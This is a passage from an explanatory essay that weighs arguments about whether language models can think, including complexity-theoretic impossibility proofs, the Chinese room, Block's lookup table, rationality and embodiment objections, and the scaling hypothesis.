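The intractability proof works by reduction. It shows that a fast solution to this problem would also give a fast solution to another problem already known to be hard, called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, you get sample pairs (x, y), where x is a string and y is a single bit. You are promised that either some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip, and you have to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these two cases apart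 is intractable.

Now suppose the engineer has a fast learning method. The engineer could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly by running it several times on the problem's samples, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behavior, then testing the resulting programs on fresh samples and keeping the best one. If that program beats chance, the first case holds, and otherwise the second does. This would contradict Hirahara's result, so the fast learning method can't exist.

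From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They apply this conclusion to single capacities, such as language and reasoning, as well as to the whole mind.

### Why the proof does not cover human data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out the gap in the proof, which is that D stands for two different things. D is the distribution of human behavior in the story about Dr. Ingenia, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. A learning method could work well on human behavior and fail on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance without creating a contradiction. The proof reaches a contradiction only if the method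 works on every distribution, and theorists have known since the 1980s that no fast method does that.

The proof doesn't depend on the data being about people. Guerzhoy notes that you could replace "human behavior" with "labels for the photos in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, and conclude that learning to classify those photos is intractable. Neural networks learned to do it in 2012. You could even conclude that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

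Human behavior is also far from arbitrary. Chess players make legal moves, and people writing English mostly follow its grammar. This structure makes learning feasible. A learning method also has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. If that bias suits the data, the method can succeed where a blind search would take impractically long. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a design that suits images. To repair the proof, one would have to describe the distribution of human behavior mathematically and show that no feasible bias suits it. Guerzhoy thinks such a proof is conceivable but sees no easy way to produce one.

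One possible repair relies on the fact that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper. For example, someone could encrypt messages with a secret key, and no learner could predict the results from the messages alone. But other people couldn't predict them either, so it is strange to require a human-like machine to do so. Guerzhoy adds that learning may become much easier if the data include the person's intermediate working. This is relevant to language models because their training data contain many worked examples.

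The very low standard of success also makes the theorem easy to compare with real systems. For a language model, the situation is a passage of text and the behavior is the next token. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, random guessing succeeds once in 200 tries even if a thousand different continuations would be acceptable. Language models have beaten that rate by a wide margin for years. Van Rooij and colleagues say existing systems fail to meet the theorem's standard, but that looks plainly false for written language, which they include.

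Defenders of the theorem could answer that it describes what happens as the passage length n grows, so success on short passages doesn't contradict it. This is logically correct, but some models could already read a million tokens at once in 2025, and a longer passage usually makes the next token easier to predict. This doesn't suggest that accuracy falls toward chance as n grows.

The proof does not show that human-like AI is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case when they object that companies talk as if human-level AI were inevitable. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it is inevitable, and doesn't claim to have shown that human behavior is learnable.

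### Counting a model's operations

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, offer a simpler argument. A model that reads N tokens, each represented by d numbers, performs roughly N²·d arithmetic operations, however hard the question is. In their measurements, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked for an explanation of renewable energy or the solution of an equation. Their theorem is that if a prompt of length N contains a task that needs on the order of n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate".

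Sikka and Sikka cite the time hierarchy theorem in their proof. The theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, shows that some problems can be solved in a given amount of time but not in substantially less. It doesn't depend on any unproven hypothesis. Sikka and Sikka also infer that one AI agent can't reliably check another's work, since checking may take more computation than either agent has.

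They misapply the theorem. A model repeats its computation for every token it writes, so the total depends on the length of the answer. Their first example is a request to list every string of k tokens from a set of n tokens. There are nᵏ such strings, and a model that lists them all makes at least one pass for each. A limit on output length may stop it from finishing, but the limit on operations per token won't. They also say the model can't correctly count the strings, but the count is nᵏ, which can be calculated without listing them.

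Their second example, multiplying two matrices, fails by their own count of operations. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. Writing both tables in the prompt takes at least 2n² tokens, so the N²·d operations in a single pass come to at least 4n⁴·d, which is more than n³.

In the third example, one agent proposes a shortest route through 20 cities and another has to confirm that no route is shorter. Sikka and Sikka stipulate that the checker may not use any shortcuts, so it must compare the proposal with every possible route, about 10¹⁷ of them. The Held–Karp algorithm, a standard method from 1962, does not examine most routes and needs around 400 million steps, which takes a laptop seconds. An agent that can write and run a short program can do this today.

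Sikka and Sikka don't believe that reasoning models escape the limit by producing a longer chain of thought. One reason they give is that the basic operation is still the same. But the results on chain of thought show that repeating a limited operation, with the text as memory, is enough to solve every problem in P. Their better reason is that a model can use only a finite number of tokens, and some problems would need far more. They cite puzzle experiments in which the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed. However, developers can raise the token limit or give the model a tool that does the computation more efficiently.

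They also concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and mention composite systems as one way around the limits. This undermines most of their argument about agents, because an agent usually makes many calls to a model and uses tools. It is still true that a model that has to answer immediately can't do an arbitrarily long calculation and may be wrong if it answers anyway, but this is a modest claim.

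They also cite a broader theorem, that every language model must sometimes hallucinate. The proof in Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses diagonalization. It puts all possible models in a numbered list and defines the correct answer to question 1 as something model 1 doesn't say, the correct answer to question 2 as something model 2 doesn't say, and so on, so every model gets something wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain errors on problems a model is able to compute, and that it offers little insight into how likely errors are. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) addresses the second gap by proving that good enough training data can make the errors as rare as one likes, and errors that rare are poor evidence that a model can't think.

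### Results that assumed too much

Many theorems about what computers can't do rest on unproven assumptions, and in October 2026 one of the most popular, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each mention three of them. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with n. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis held that for similar problems with longer conditions, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2ⁿ settings. The strong version implies the ordinary one, so it is false too.

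OpenAI and Anthropic each published such a refutation on October 26, both found by AI models. Lance Fortnow covered the news in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, a post on *Computational Complexity*, his blog with Gasarch (2026). The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in time that scales roughly like exp(n/√log n), according to a blog post by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson that month (2026). Because √log n grows without limit, the algorithm eventually beats any exponential. But √log n grows very slowly, reaching only about 3.7 for a million variables, so hard cases of 3-SAT are still hard in practice.

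Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę* (2026). Their conclusions may still be true, but they would need proofs that don't rely on it. Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis with Russell Impagliazzo, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the research built around it would not simply disappear.

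One of the affected results is about transformers. In 2023, Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde proved that if the strong hypothesis is true, computing attention, the step in which each position gathers information from others, must take time proportional to N², where N is the length of the input. The hypothesis is false, so a much faster method may exist. The result limited only speed, not what models can do. Sikka and Sikka cite the paper, but the refutation doesn't affect their argument, which depends only on the number of operations that models perform now.

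The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues assumes instead that no fast algorithm, even one that uses random numbers, can solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. This assumption is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P and NP are different, which remains open. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* (2026) explains that the new algorithm doesn't settle that conjecture, because its running time is still not polynomial.

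So their theorem still holds, but the refutation weakens their description of it. By "intractable" they mean only that no polynomial-time method exists. That doesn't make the running time "astronomical" for situations of ordinary complexity, because a running time can grow faster than any polynomial and still be manageable for fairly large inputs. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the usual reason to expect much longer running times.

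### Applying the theorems to people

People think, so any argument from these theorems that would also rule out human thought contains a mistake.

The one-pass limit has a close human counterpart. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a person can take perhaps a hundred sequential steps before giving a snap answer. Nobody can glance at a list of a thousand swaps and say where the ball ends up. People follow the list with a finger or make notes, and we count that as thinking, so it would be odd not to count the notes a model writes.

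Sikka and Sikka's argument applies even more strongly to people. Someone who checked one route per second would need about three billion years to finish the 20-city problem, but an engineer who gives the job to a computer is still capable of thought. The diagonal proof about hallucination covers anything whose answers a computer could in principle reproduce, so it also covers people if human cognition is computation.

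Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is harder to apply to human brains, because they claim only that nobody can recover human cognition from data, and they accept that brains run it. Evolution is not an obvious counterexample, since it had billions of years and was not copying anything. Children are a more awkward case for the theorem. They learn to talk and behave like the people nearby from a limited sample of what those people do. They can surely do this because they are born with brains that suit the task. But such a brain provides an inductive bias, and the theorem gives no reason why a machine couldn't have a good one too.

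The remaining option is to deny that human thought is computable. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system a mind is. This argument passes the check because it treats people and machines differently from the start. The standard objection is that brains are physical and computers can simulate physical systems. In its strongest form, the objection relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer could simulate any physical process. That principle is plausible but not a theorem, so the objection is not a proof. The argument for impossibility has a bigger gap, though. It assumes that a machine has to model a mind to match what the mind can do, but chess programs overtook the world champion without modeling anyone's brain.

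## The case that no performance would amount to human-like thinking

Some philosophers hold that a machine could match everything a person might say and still not think. Descartes held that no machine could give a fitting answer to whatever people said to it, so he considered conversation a good way to tell machines from people. Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models now appear to challenge that prediction. A critic can abandon the prediction and still argue that language models cannot think because of the kind of thing they are.

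### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) was a response to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man orders a hamburger, gets a burned one and storms out without paying, these programs could work out that he didn't eat it, although this isn't stated in the story. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story. Searle called this claim "strong AI" and set out to refute it. He had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

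Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but he can follow the rules to match symbols by their shapes and choose which ones to hand back. To the people outside, the three batches are a script, a story and questions, the rules are a program, and the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still understands none of the Chinese. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

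Searle regards the brain as a machine that thinks, and he allows that another machine with the same causal powers could think too. But he claims that no program could supply those powers, whatever they are.

The best-known reply, which Searle credits to UC Berkeley, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by imagining that the man memorizes all of it and works outdoors. The system is then just a part of him, and Searle says that since the man doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him does.

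That last step is doubtful, because something inside a host can have an ability that the host lacks. A laptop, for example, can run a simulated second computer that opens files the laptop's own operating system can't read. Searle objects that the memorized system knows only the shapes of symbols, but this assumes the point in dispute. He complains that his opponents credit the system with understanding only because it passes the test. Both complaints seem fair, and they leave the question open.

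Intuitions about the example are also hard to trust at a realistic scale. GPT-3 performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each of its 175 billion adjustable numbers. At one operation a second, a man doing this in his head would need about 11,000 years to produce one token.

If Searle is right, two systems could both pass every test of conversation even though only one of them understands. His argument implies nothing about how a system will behave, so neither a model's successes nor its mistakes are evidence about whether he is right.

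### Block's table of conversations

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argues against defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. He imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep that party's character consistent, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

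The machine that uses the list is very simple. A judge types a sentence, and the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It can pass any hour-long test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun beforehand.

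Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, as Black against one and White against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. His chess is brilliant, but once you know his method, you no longer think Jones himself is brilliant.

These examples show that identical behavior can come from an intelligent process or an unintelligent one, so whether behavior is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. Block calls this view psychologism. It doesn't require a thinker to work the way people do. Block says it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent because their mental mechanisms differed from ours. He adds that a machine built to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents. The argument is therefore a reason to examine how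 language models work, but it doesn't settle whether their internal processes are intelligent.

A table like Block's could not physically exist. Using admittedly arbitrary figures, Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even with one conversation stored on each atom, the table would need 10¹⁴²⁰ universes. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that the table is still finite. Block answers that it only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is by definition.

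He is right about that target. But someone who infers from a long conversation that a chatbot can think is usually weighing evidence rather than defining a word. The evidence only has to favor thinking over the other explanations that could be true, and the table can't be one of them because it would have to be larger than the universe.

A language model also could not be a smaller table of the same kind. By Block's figures, a table with just one reply to each possible opening sentence would have 10¹⁵ entries, nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3 has adjustable numbers. Millière and Buckner note that models memorize some passages word for word, but can memorize only a limited amount and also write text that appears nowhere in their training data. A critic can still suspect that models stay close to remembered examples. Unlike Block's thought experiment, this suspicion can be tested, because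 if it is right, performance should collapse on problems that are unlike the examples.

Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) emphasizes that the lookup table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and asks whether another method could pass the test with resources that grow only polynomially. This suggests a better definition of intelligence, as the ability to converse sensibly without exponentially growing resources.

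Block considered a similar amendment and pointed out that it already concedes his main point, since it sets a condition on the internal process. He also offers another counterexample, a computer that works out what you would type by tracking every particle in your body. It could carry on for years without the resources it needs growing exponentially. Block thinks this computer would not be intelligent, because it would only be calculating trajectories. Far fewer people will agree with him about this computer than about the table, because the simulation would contain a counterpart to every process in your brain, while the table contains only finished replies.

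### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, do without thought experiments. Their argument has two premises:

- R1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
- R2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.

It follows that ChatGPT doesn't think, since otherwise it would be both rational and not rational. The argument is valid, so whether it is sound depends on whether its premises are true.

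*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) sets out the definitions behind the argument. A thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with. Stoljar and Zhang defend R1 by imagining an individual who never responds correctly to the evidence. They think it better to assume that this individual isn't a thinker than to call it an extremely irrational one. They accept that thinkers make mistakes, as psychological research on human biases shows.

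R2 relies on the difference between using a word and talking about it. Paris is a city, but "Paris" is a word with five letters. Stoljar and Zhang hold that if ChatGPT had beliefs to reason from, they would all be about patterns among tokens. It might believe, for example, that "the ground is wet" often comes after "it rained". That belief about sentences doesn't support any conclusion about the ground. ChatGPT would constantly make the mistake of drawing such conclusions, they argue, so it would not be rational.

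Gottlieb and colleagues reject R1 because an irrational thinker's bad inferences are still inferences, and making inferences is a way of thinking. A teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's proof doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. They consider three quite different theories of inference and find that each allows for bad inferences, or at least for a capacity to infer that sometimes fails.

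Stoljar and Zhang's defense of R1 also has a gap. Their example is someone who never reasons correctly, but they define a thinker as irrational if it fails to reason correctly most of the time. A person who got 60 percent of inferences wrong would be irrational by that definition but would obviously still think.

R2 also has problems. Stoljar and Zhang concede that ChatGPT's conclusions might also be about tokens, in which case its inferences could be correct. They think this does little to help their opponents, but a system that reasons correctly about tokens is rational by their definition. The claim that a model's states can only be about tokens is also close to the conclusion of the octopus argument, so the objections to that argument apply to R2 as well.

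Stoljar and Zhang's argument makes a prediction of sorts, because if ChatGPT's apparent beliefs about the world had no proper support, its correct answers to new questions would be hard to explain. They can say that giving correct answers is not the same as making correct inferences, but they would still need to explain why ChatGPT keeps answering correctly.

### Thinking by association

After rejecting R1, Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that models might think, but only by association. In association, one thought sets off another without reasoning in between, as "Paris" might make you think of France. They argue that if models think at all, this is probably the only way they do it, but they don't claim to know that models think.

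To tell whether a transition from one thought to another is an inference or an association, Gottlieb and colleagues propose looking at what can change it. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, someone who vomits after eating lutefisk will feel sick at the smell of it, even after learning that the fish had been poisoned. The reaction can change through extinction, in which the person meets the smell repeatedly without getting sick, or through counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite feeling to the smell. An inference, unlike an association, can also give way to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that every direct way of changing a model's transitions works like extinction or counterconditioning, so the transitions are probably associations.

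Gottlieb and colleagues start with further pretraining, which can weaken a learned link through extinction. A toy model that has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will always put "furiously" after "sleep". If it then trains on all of Wikipedia, where the two words hardly ever occur together, the link fades. Human ratings work like counterconditioning. If raters give low scores to the reply "that's a stupid question", the model stops producing it. Developers can also make a model's choice of tokens more random, but Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to putting electrodes in a brain, because it doesn't act on any particular transition between tokens.

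Conversation is the difficult case for Gottlieb and colleagues. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9, and they grant that this looks more like real learning than association. But a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, stay fixed during a conversation, and Gottlieb and colleagues think any beliefs it has must be stored there. On this view, nothing a user writes can become one of the model's beliefs, so the model can't act on it as a reason, because acting for a reason requires believing it.

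This is the weakest part of their case. People with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within minutes, but you can still talk them out of a mistake during it. The new belief never reaches long-term memory, yet we don't say they merely associate. The lutefisk test also seems to favor the other side. Telling the diner about the poison changes nothing, but telling a model that you got a figure wrong usually changes its answer and the steps that depended on that figure.

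Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that changing an answer isn't the same as responding to a reason. But they offered their test as a way to settle that question by observation. If no conversation can count as evidence that a model responds to reasons, the test can give only one result for current models. The test would be more informative for a model that kept learning while in use, one of the abilities Lin says current models lack.

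### Bodies and things that matter

The philosopher and psychologist Anthony Chemero (2023) points to another difference in *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*. People are living bodies among other people, in a material and cultural world, and they have to keep themselves alive. That gives them a reason to care what happens. In the University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker*, Chemero says that language models, by contrast, "don't give a damn".

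Chemero grants that AI is intelligent in the everyday sense of the word and denies only that it is intelligent in the way people are. This position is strong if "human-like thinking" includes having something at stake, but weaker if the phrase means reasoning and understanding, because these can exist without caring. Someone with severe depression may care about almost nothing and still do long division. Chemero could answer that the depressed person still has a body that regulates itself and a past full of things that mattered. This may explain how people come to think, but it doesn't show that thinking couldn't arise in another way.

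*Large Models of What?* (2024) makes a related case about language, drawing on enactive cognitive science, which treats the mind as something that living creatures do in dealing with their surroundings. On this view, language is a risky activity that people take part in with their bodies, not a stock of text that a machine could model. The paper's example is algospeak, the coded vocabulary people use to get past automated moderation online. People who write "unalive" for "kill" have something to say and risk having the platform remove it, while a model that learns the word from them doesn't face that risk.

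Some versions of the embodiment argument do make predictions. The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world*, a 2023 essay about GPT-3, says that people who understand the term "paper sandwich wrapper" know how the wrapper feels and what else they could do with it, such as scrunching it into a ball or covering their hair with it. If so, a system without a body should be poor at thinking of new uses for objects. But current assistants typically suggest sensible ones, so either text teaches much of this knowledge or the task doesn't require a body.

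Millière and Buckner describe an argument that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. On this account, representation depends on whether a system's training favored internal states because they tracked facts about the world. Human raters who reward accurate answers may train a model without a body in this way, but having a body would not be enough for a robot whose training never favored such states.

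### Being answerable to others

Some philosophers think that to reason is to take part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons, in which participants have to stand by what they claim. If an engineer tells you that a bridge is safe, you can ask for the calculations, and you can hold the engineer responsible if the bridge falls down. A language model can produce the same sentence, but it can't lose a license or owe anyone an explanation, so on this view it isn't reasoning.

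Gottlieb and colleagues describe Paul Boghossian's view that when people make an inference, they take their premises to support their conclusion. Taking the premises this way is something the person does, which is why others can hold people responsible for reasoning badly.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* describes Gubelmann's argument that training on human feedback brings models into some practices governed by norms, and that this gives their words meaning. The paper disagrees, holding that people use models within such practices but the models don't participate in them. Similarly, an accountant may use a pocket calculator to do the books, but people expect the accountant, not the calculator, to justify the total.

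The analogy is less convincing for a system that can defend its answer, admit an error and correct it. Such a system still can't bear the consequences of its answer, but it is doubtful that reasoning requires this. A fifteen-year-old can't sign a binding contract but may reason well about one. If bearing consequences made the difference, a new law that let AI agents own property and pay damages might cause them to begin reasoning on the day it took effect, even though nothing inside them had changed. It seems more natural to say that the law would change only their legal status.

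This is a serious reason to be careful about letting models make decisions for people, but we can't use it to predict how good those decisions would be.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalism is the main philosophical alternative to these views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it as the view that causal roles, rather than the material that plays them, define mental states. The belief that it is raining is, roughly, whatever state rain normally causes and that leads someone who wants to stay dry to pick up an umbrella. Neurons can play this role, and in principle so can transistors.

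A functionalist can agree with Block that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, because a table of finished replies has no internal states that interact as beliefs and desires do. But if the rules in Searle's room reproduce all the causal relations among a Chinese speaker's mental states, a functionalist will disagree with Searle and say that the system understands. Searle replies that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. A simulated calculation does produce the answer, however, and it isn't obvious whether thinking is more like a rainstorm or a calculation.

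In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) argues that AI will permanently fall short only if some essential part of cognition is not computable, and that there is no generally accepted argument that any part is noncomputable. Conscious experience is a possible exception. A critic could accept this defense of machines in general and still doubt that training language models leads to the right program. Functionalism doesn't imply that any current model thinks, but it predicts that a system whose states played all the same roles as a person's would respond as a person would in both strange and familiar situations.

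### The redescription fallacy

Critics often infer what language models can't do from a description of how they work. In one version, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, critics argue that pretraining teaches models to predict tokens, so predicting tokens is all they do and they can't reason. This inference leaves out post-training and fails to distinguish, as Scott Alexander does, between the task that shaped a system and how the resulting system works.

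The same kind of inference would also imply that people don't understand anything, because a brain consists of cells that pass ions through their membranes, and no membrane understands anything. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, make a similar criticism and describe the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for explaining a system that processes information: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. "It multiplies matrices" is a true answer at a low level, but it leaves open whether the multiplications together carry out a procedure for checking a proof.

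The charge doesn't apply to every argument here. Block describes his machine completely, leaving nothing to describe at a higher level. Gottlieb and colleagues explicitly deny committing the fallacy, and their denial is fair because they allow that models may have minds. Searle's case is less clear, because "uninterpreted formal symbols" is a low-level description, but he relies mainly on the claim that he would know if he understood Chinese.

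*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* comes closer to the fallacy. It appeals to Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, to argue that we shouldn't credit models with understanding when statistical pattern-matching explains their behavior well enough. But "pattern-matching" doesn't explain why a model gave a correct proof instead of an incorrect one. An explanation would have to identify the patterns and show how the model used them, and that process might count as reasoning.

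However, the charge only removes a bad argument against AI thinking. A thermostat also has a low-level description, and although that doesn't rule out thought, it gives us no reason to believe that thermostats think.

### Which parrot claims evidence could refute

Rapaport quotes Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that an oral examination can reveal whether someone "really understands something" or has learned it "parrot fashion". But people who call language models stochastic parrots may mean at least seven different things, and questioning a model could settle only some of those claims.

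| What the critic claims | What it predicts about behavior | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model only repeats which words followed which in its training text | Failure on new combinations | Correct answers to problems absent from the text |
| Its skills are surface patterns left over from training | Collapse when a familiar problem changes | Reliable success on changed problems |
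| It can't update its beliefs after training | Answers that ignore new information | Answers that change appropriately during a conversation |
| It lacks the internal steps that make up reasoning | Depends on which steps the critic names | Finding those steps inside the model |
| It has no goals of its own | Little persistence when a plan fails | Flexible pursuit of an aim, if aims that come from training count |
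| It can't answer for what it claims | Nothing | Only a change in how people treat it |
| It lacks consciousness or a soul | Nothing | No behavior at all |

GPT-3's performance on sums has already refuted the claim about repeating word sequences. The claim about surface patterns is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one skill to another. The claim about updating is false if learning within a conversation counts as updating. If it doesn't, the claim is true of models whose weights stay fixed, but developers could let the weights change.

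Whether the claims about reasoning and goals can be tested depends on how critics define those terms. If a critic says that reasoning requires, for instance, a rule that works regardless of subject matter, researchers can look for one. The claim becomes untestable if the critic dismisses every mechanism they find as not "real" reasoning. On goals, Millière and Buckner describe Butlin's proposal that an agent is a system that can learn to choose actions because they help it reach a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet that standard, but by the same account most of them lack desires in a fuller sense because designers set their goals.

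No performance could refute the claims about accountability and consciousness, but that doesn't make them false. A critic who relies on either claim can't cite a model's mistakes as support for it, because the claim would apply equally to a model that made no mistakes.

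## The case that predicting text well requires wider abilities

Premise 5 of the argument for capacity is that a network can learn a lot from surface patterns, but only up to a point. People write down the results of calculations, plans and things they saw happen. Once a network has learned spelling, grammar and which words go together, many of its remaining errors are on words that depend on one of those results. According to the argument, the network has to model whatever produced those words to remove these errors.

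Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known illustration of this argument in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He described a long detective novel with many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal the criminal, and the text stops just before the name. Someone who knows grammar can predict that a name comes next, and a list of the characters might narrow it to a dozen candidates, but doing much better than that requires having followed the plot.

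A network could guess the culprit without following the plot if its training data included a review that gives away the ending, or if it had learned that the culprit is rarely the obvious suspect. Following the plot would also help little in this example, since it improves the prediction of one word in a book of perhaps 100,000.

### What a small fall in loss can contain

The essayist Gwern Branwen developed the argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written soon after GPT-3 appeared. Gwern measures loss in bits. Giving the right answer a probability of one half costs one bit, and each further halving of the probability costs another. As training goes on, the loss per character falls roughly like this:

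| What the network has learned | Loss in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is, and how often spaces come | 5 |
| Which words exist, and how punctuation works | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to appear together | just under 3 |
| Enough word order for some sentences to make sense | 2 |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| What people know when they play the same guessing game | 0.7 |

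Most of the improvement in prediction comes before the text a model generates makes any sense. Gwern gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A network that picks "he" or "she" at random loses one bit at that word, while one that has learned that Janelle is usually a woman's name loses almost nothing. Because the sentence has 73 characters, the difference is only about 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. If a story describes someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead, the average changes by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

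Gwern concludes that the last small improvements in predicting text require most of what we call intelligence. According to the scaling hypothesis, once developers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks on more data, and sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict so many kinds of text at once.

Gwern's further suggestion that a model which predicted text as well as people do would have to understand it has not held up. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues had people and language models play the same guessing game, and the people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. Few people would say that model understood more than the people it beat. It presumably won by better estimating how often common words appear, which can easily make up for missing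 the murderer's name. A perfect predictor would still need to get the name right, but a model can have a good average score without being able to do that.

### One sum in 100,000 tokens

A network that can add, for example, can predict sums in text better than one that can't. Suppose a training text contains "347 + 285 = 632", where the answer is a single token. A network that can't add, but has learned to predict a number there, might spread its probability evenly over 1,000 possible answers. Its loss on that token would be log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A network that can add assigns nearly all its probability to 632, so its loss is close to zero.

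If one token in 100,000 is the answer to such a sum, learning to add lowers the average loss by 10/100,000, or 0.0001 bits per token. This reduction is too small to see on a graph of the loss, but only because sums are rare. A trillion tokens of text would contain ten million of them, and each time the network got one badly wrong, gradient descent would adjust it.

The network could reduce that loss by memorizing answers. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so it would need to store 900 × 900 = 810,000 answers to cover every ordered pair. The method children learn at school needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying.

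A table of answers for all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers would take up about a megabyte, which a network the size of GPT-3 could hold easily. Ten million examples might be enough to fill it, but GPT-3's training data contained very few of the sums that its developers tested it on, so real text is less helpful for this. A table for six-digit numbers would be impractical because it would need 810 billion entries, more than four times as many as GPT-3 has adjustable numbers. The school method would need only a few more steps.

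Gwern expects networks to start with the table. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method for addition would take up, so while there are few examples, memorizing them lowers the loss using less space. The table has to grow as more examples arrive, so at some point the general method takes up less space, and Gwern thinks the switch to it may be sudden. Researchers can test this by looking inside trained networks.

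### Shortcuts that are good enough

A critic can reply that real networks stop well short of the general method. The loss formula gives this reply some support because it rewards rough estimates. Raising the probability of the correct answer from one in 1,000 to one in 100 lowers the loss by 3.3 bits, as much as raising it from one in ten to certainty. A network that can only estimate the size of a sum, and so narrows the answer from 1,000 candidates to ten, has already removed two thirds of the roughly 10 bits of loss.

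AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) describes asking an old Llama model from Meta how many faces each half of a cube has after you cut the cube in two. The model answered three, half of six. Halving the number is a shortcut that works for a bag of six apples, but each half of a cube cut straight across has six faces. Newer models get this right.

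We can't use the loss argument to predict which skills a network will learn properly and which it will approximate with shortcuts. The argument implies only that a better method would reduce the loss wherever a shortcut still makes errors. The network can learn that method only if it is big enough and is trained on enough examples, and if gradient descent can reach the method in small steps that each reduce the loss a little. Even then, because of the one-pass limit, the network can't do some long calculations when the text doesn't show the working, however much they would reduce the loss.

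So premise 5 gives us reason to expect that better predictors will have more of the abilities used to write the text, but it doesn't guarantee any particular one.

### A training goal does not describe the trained system

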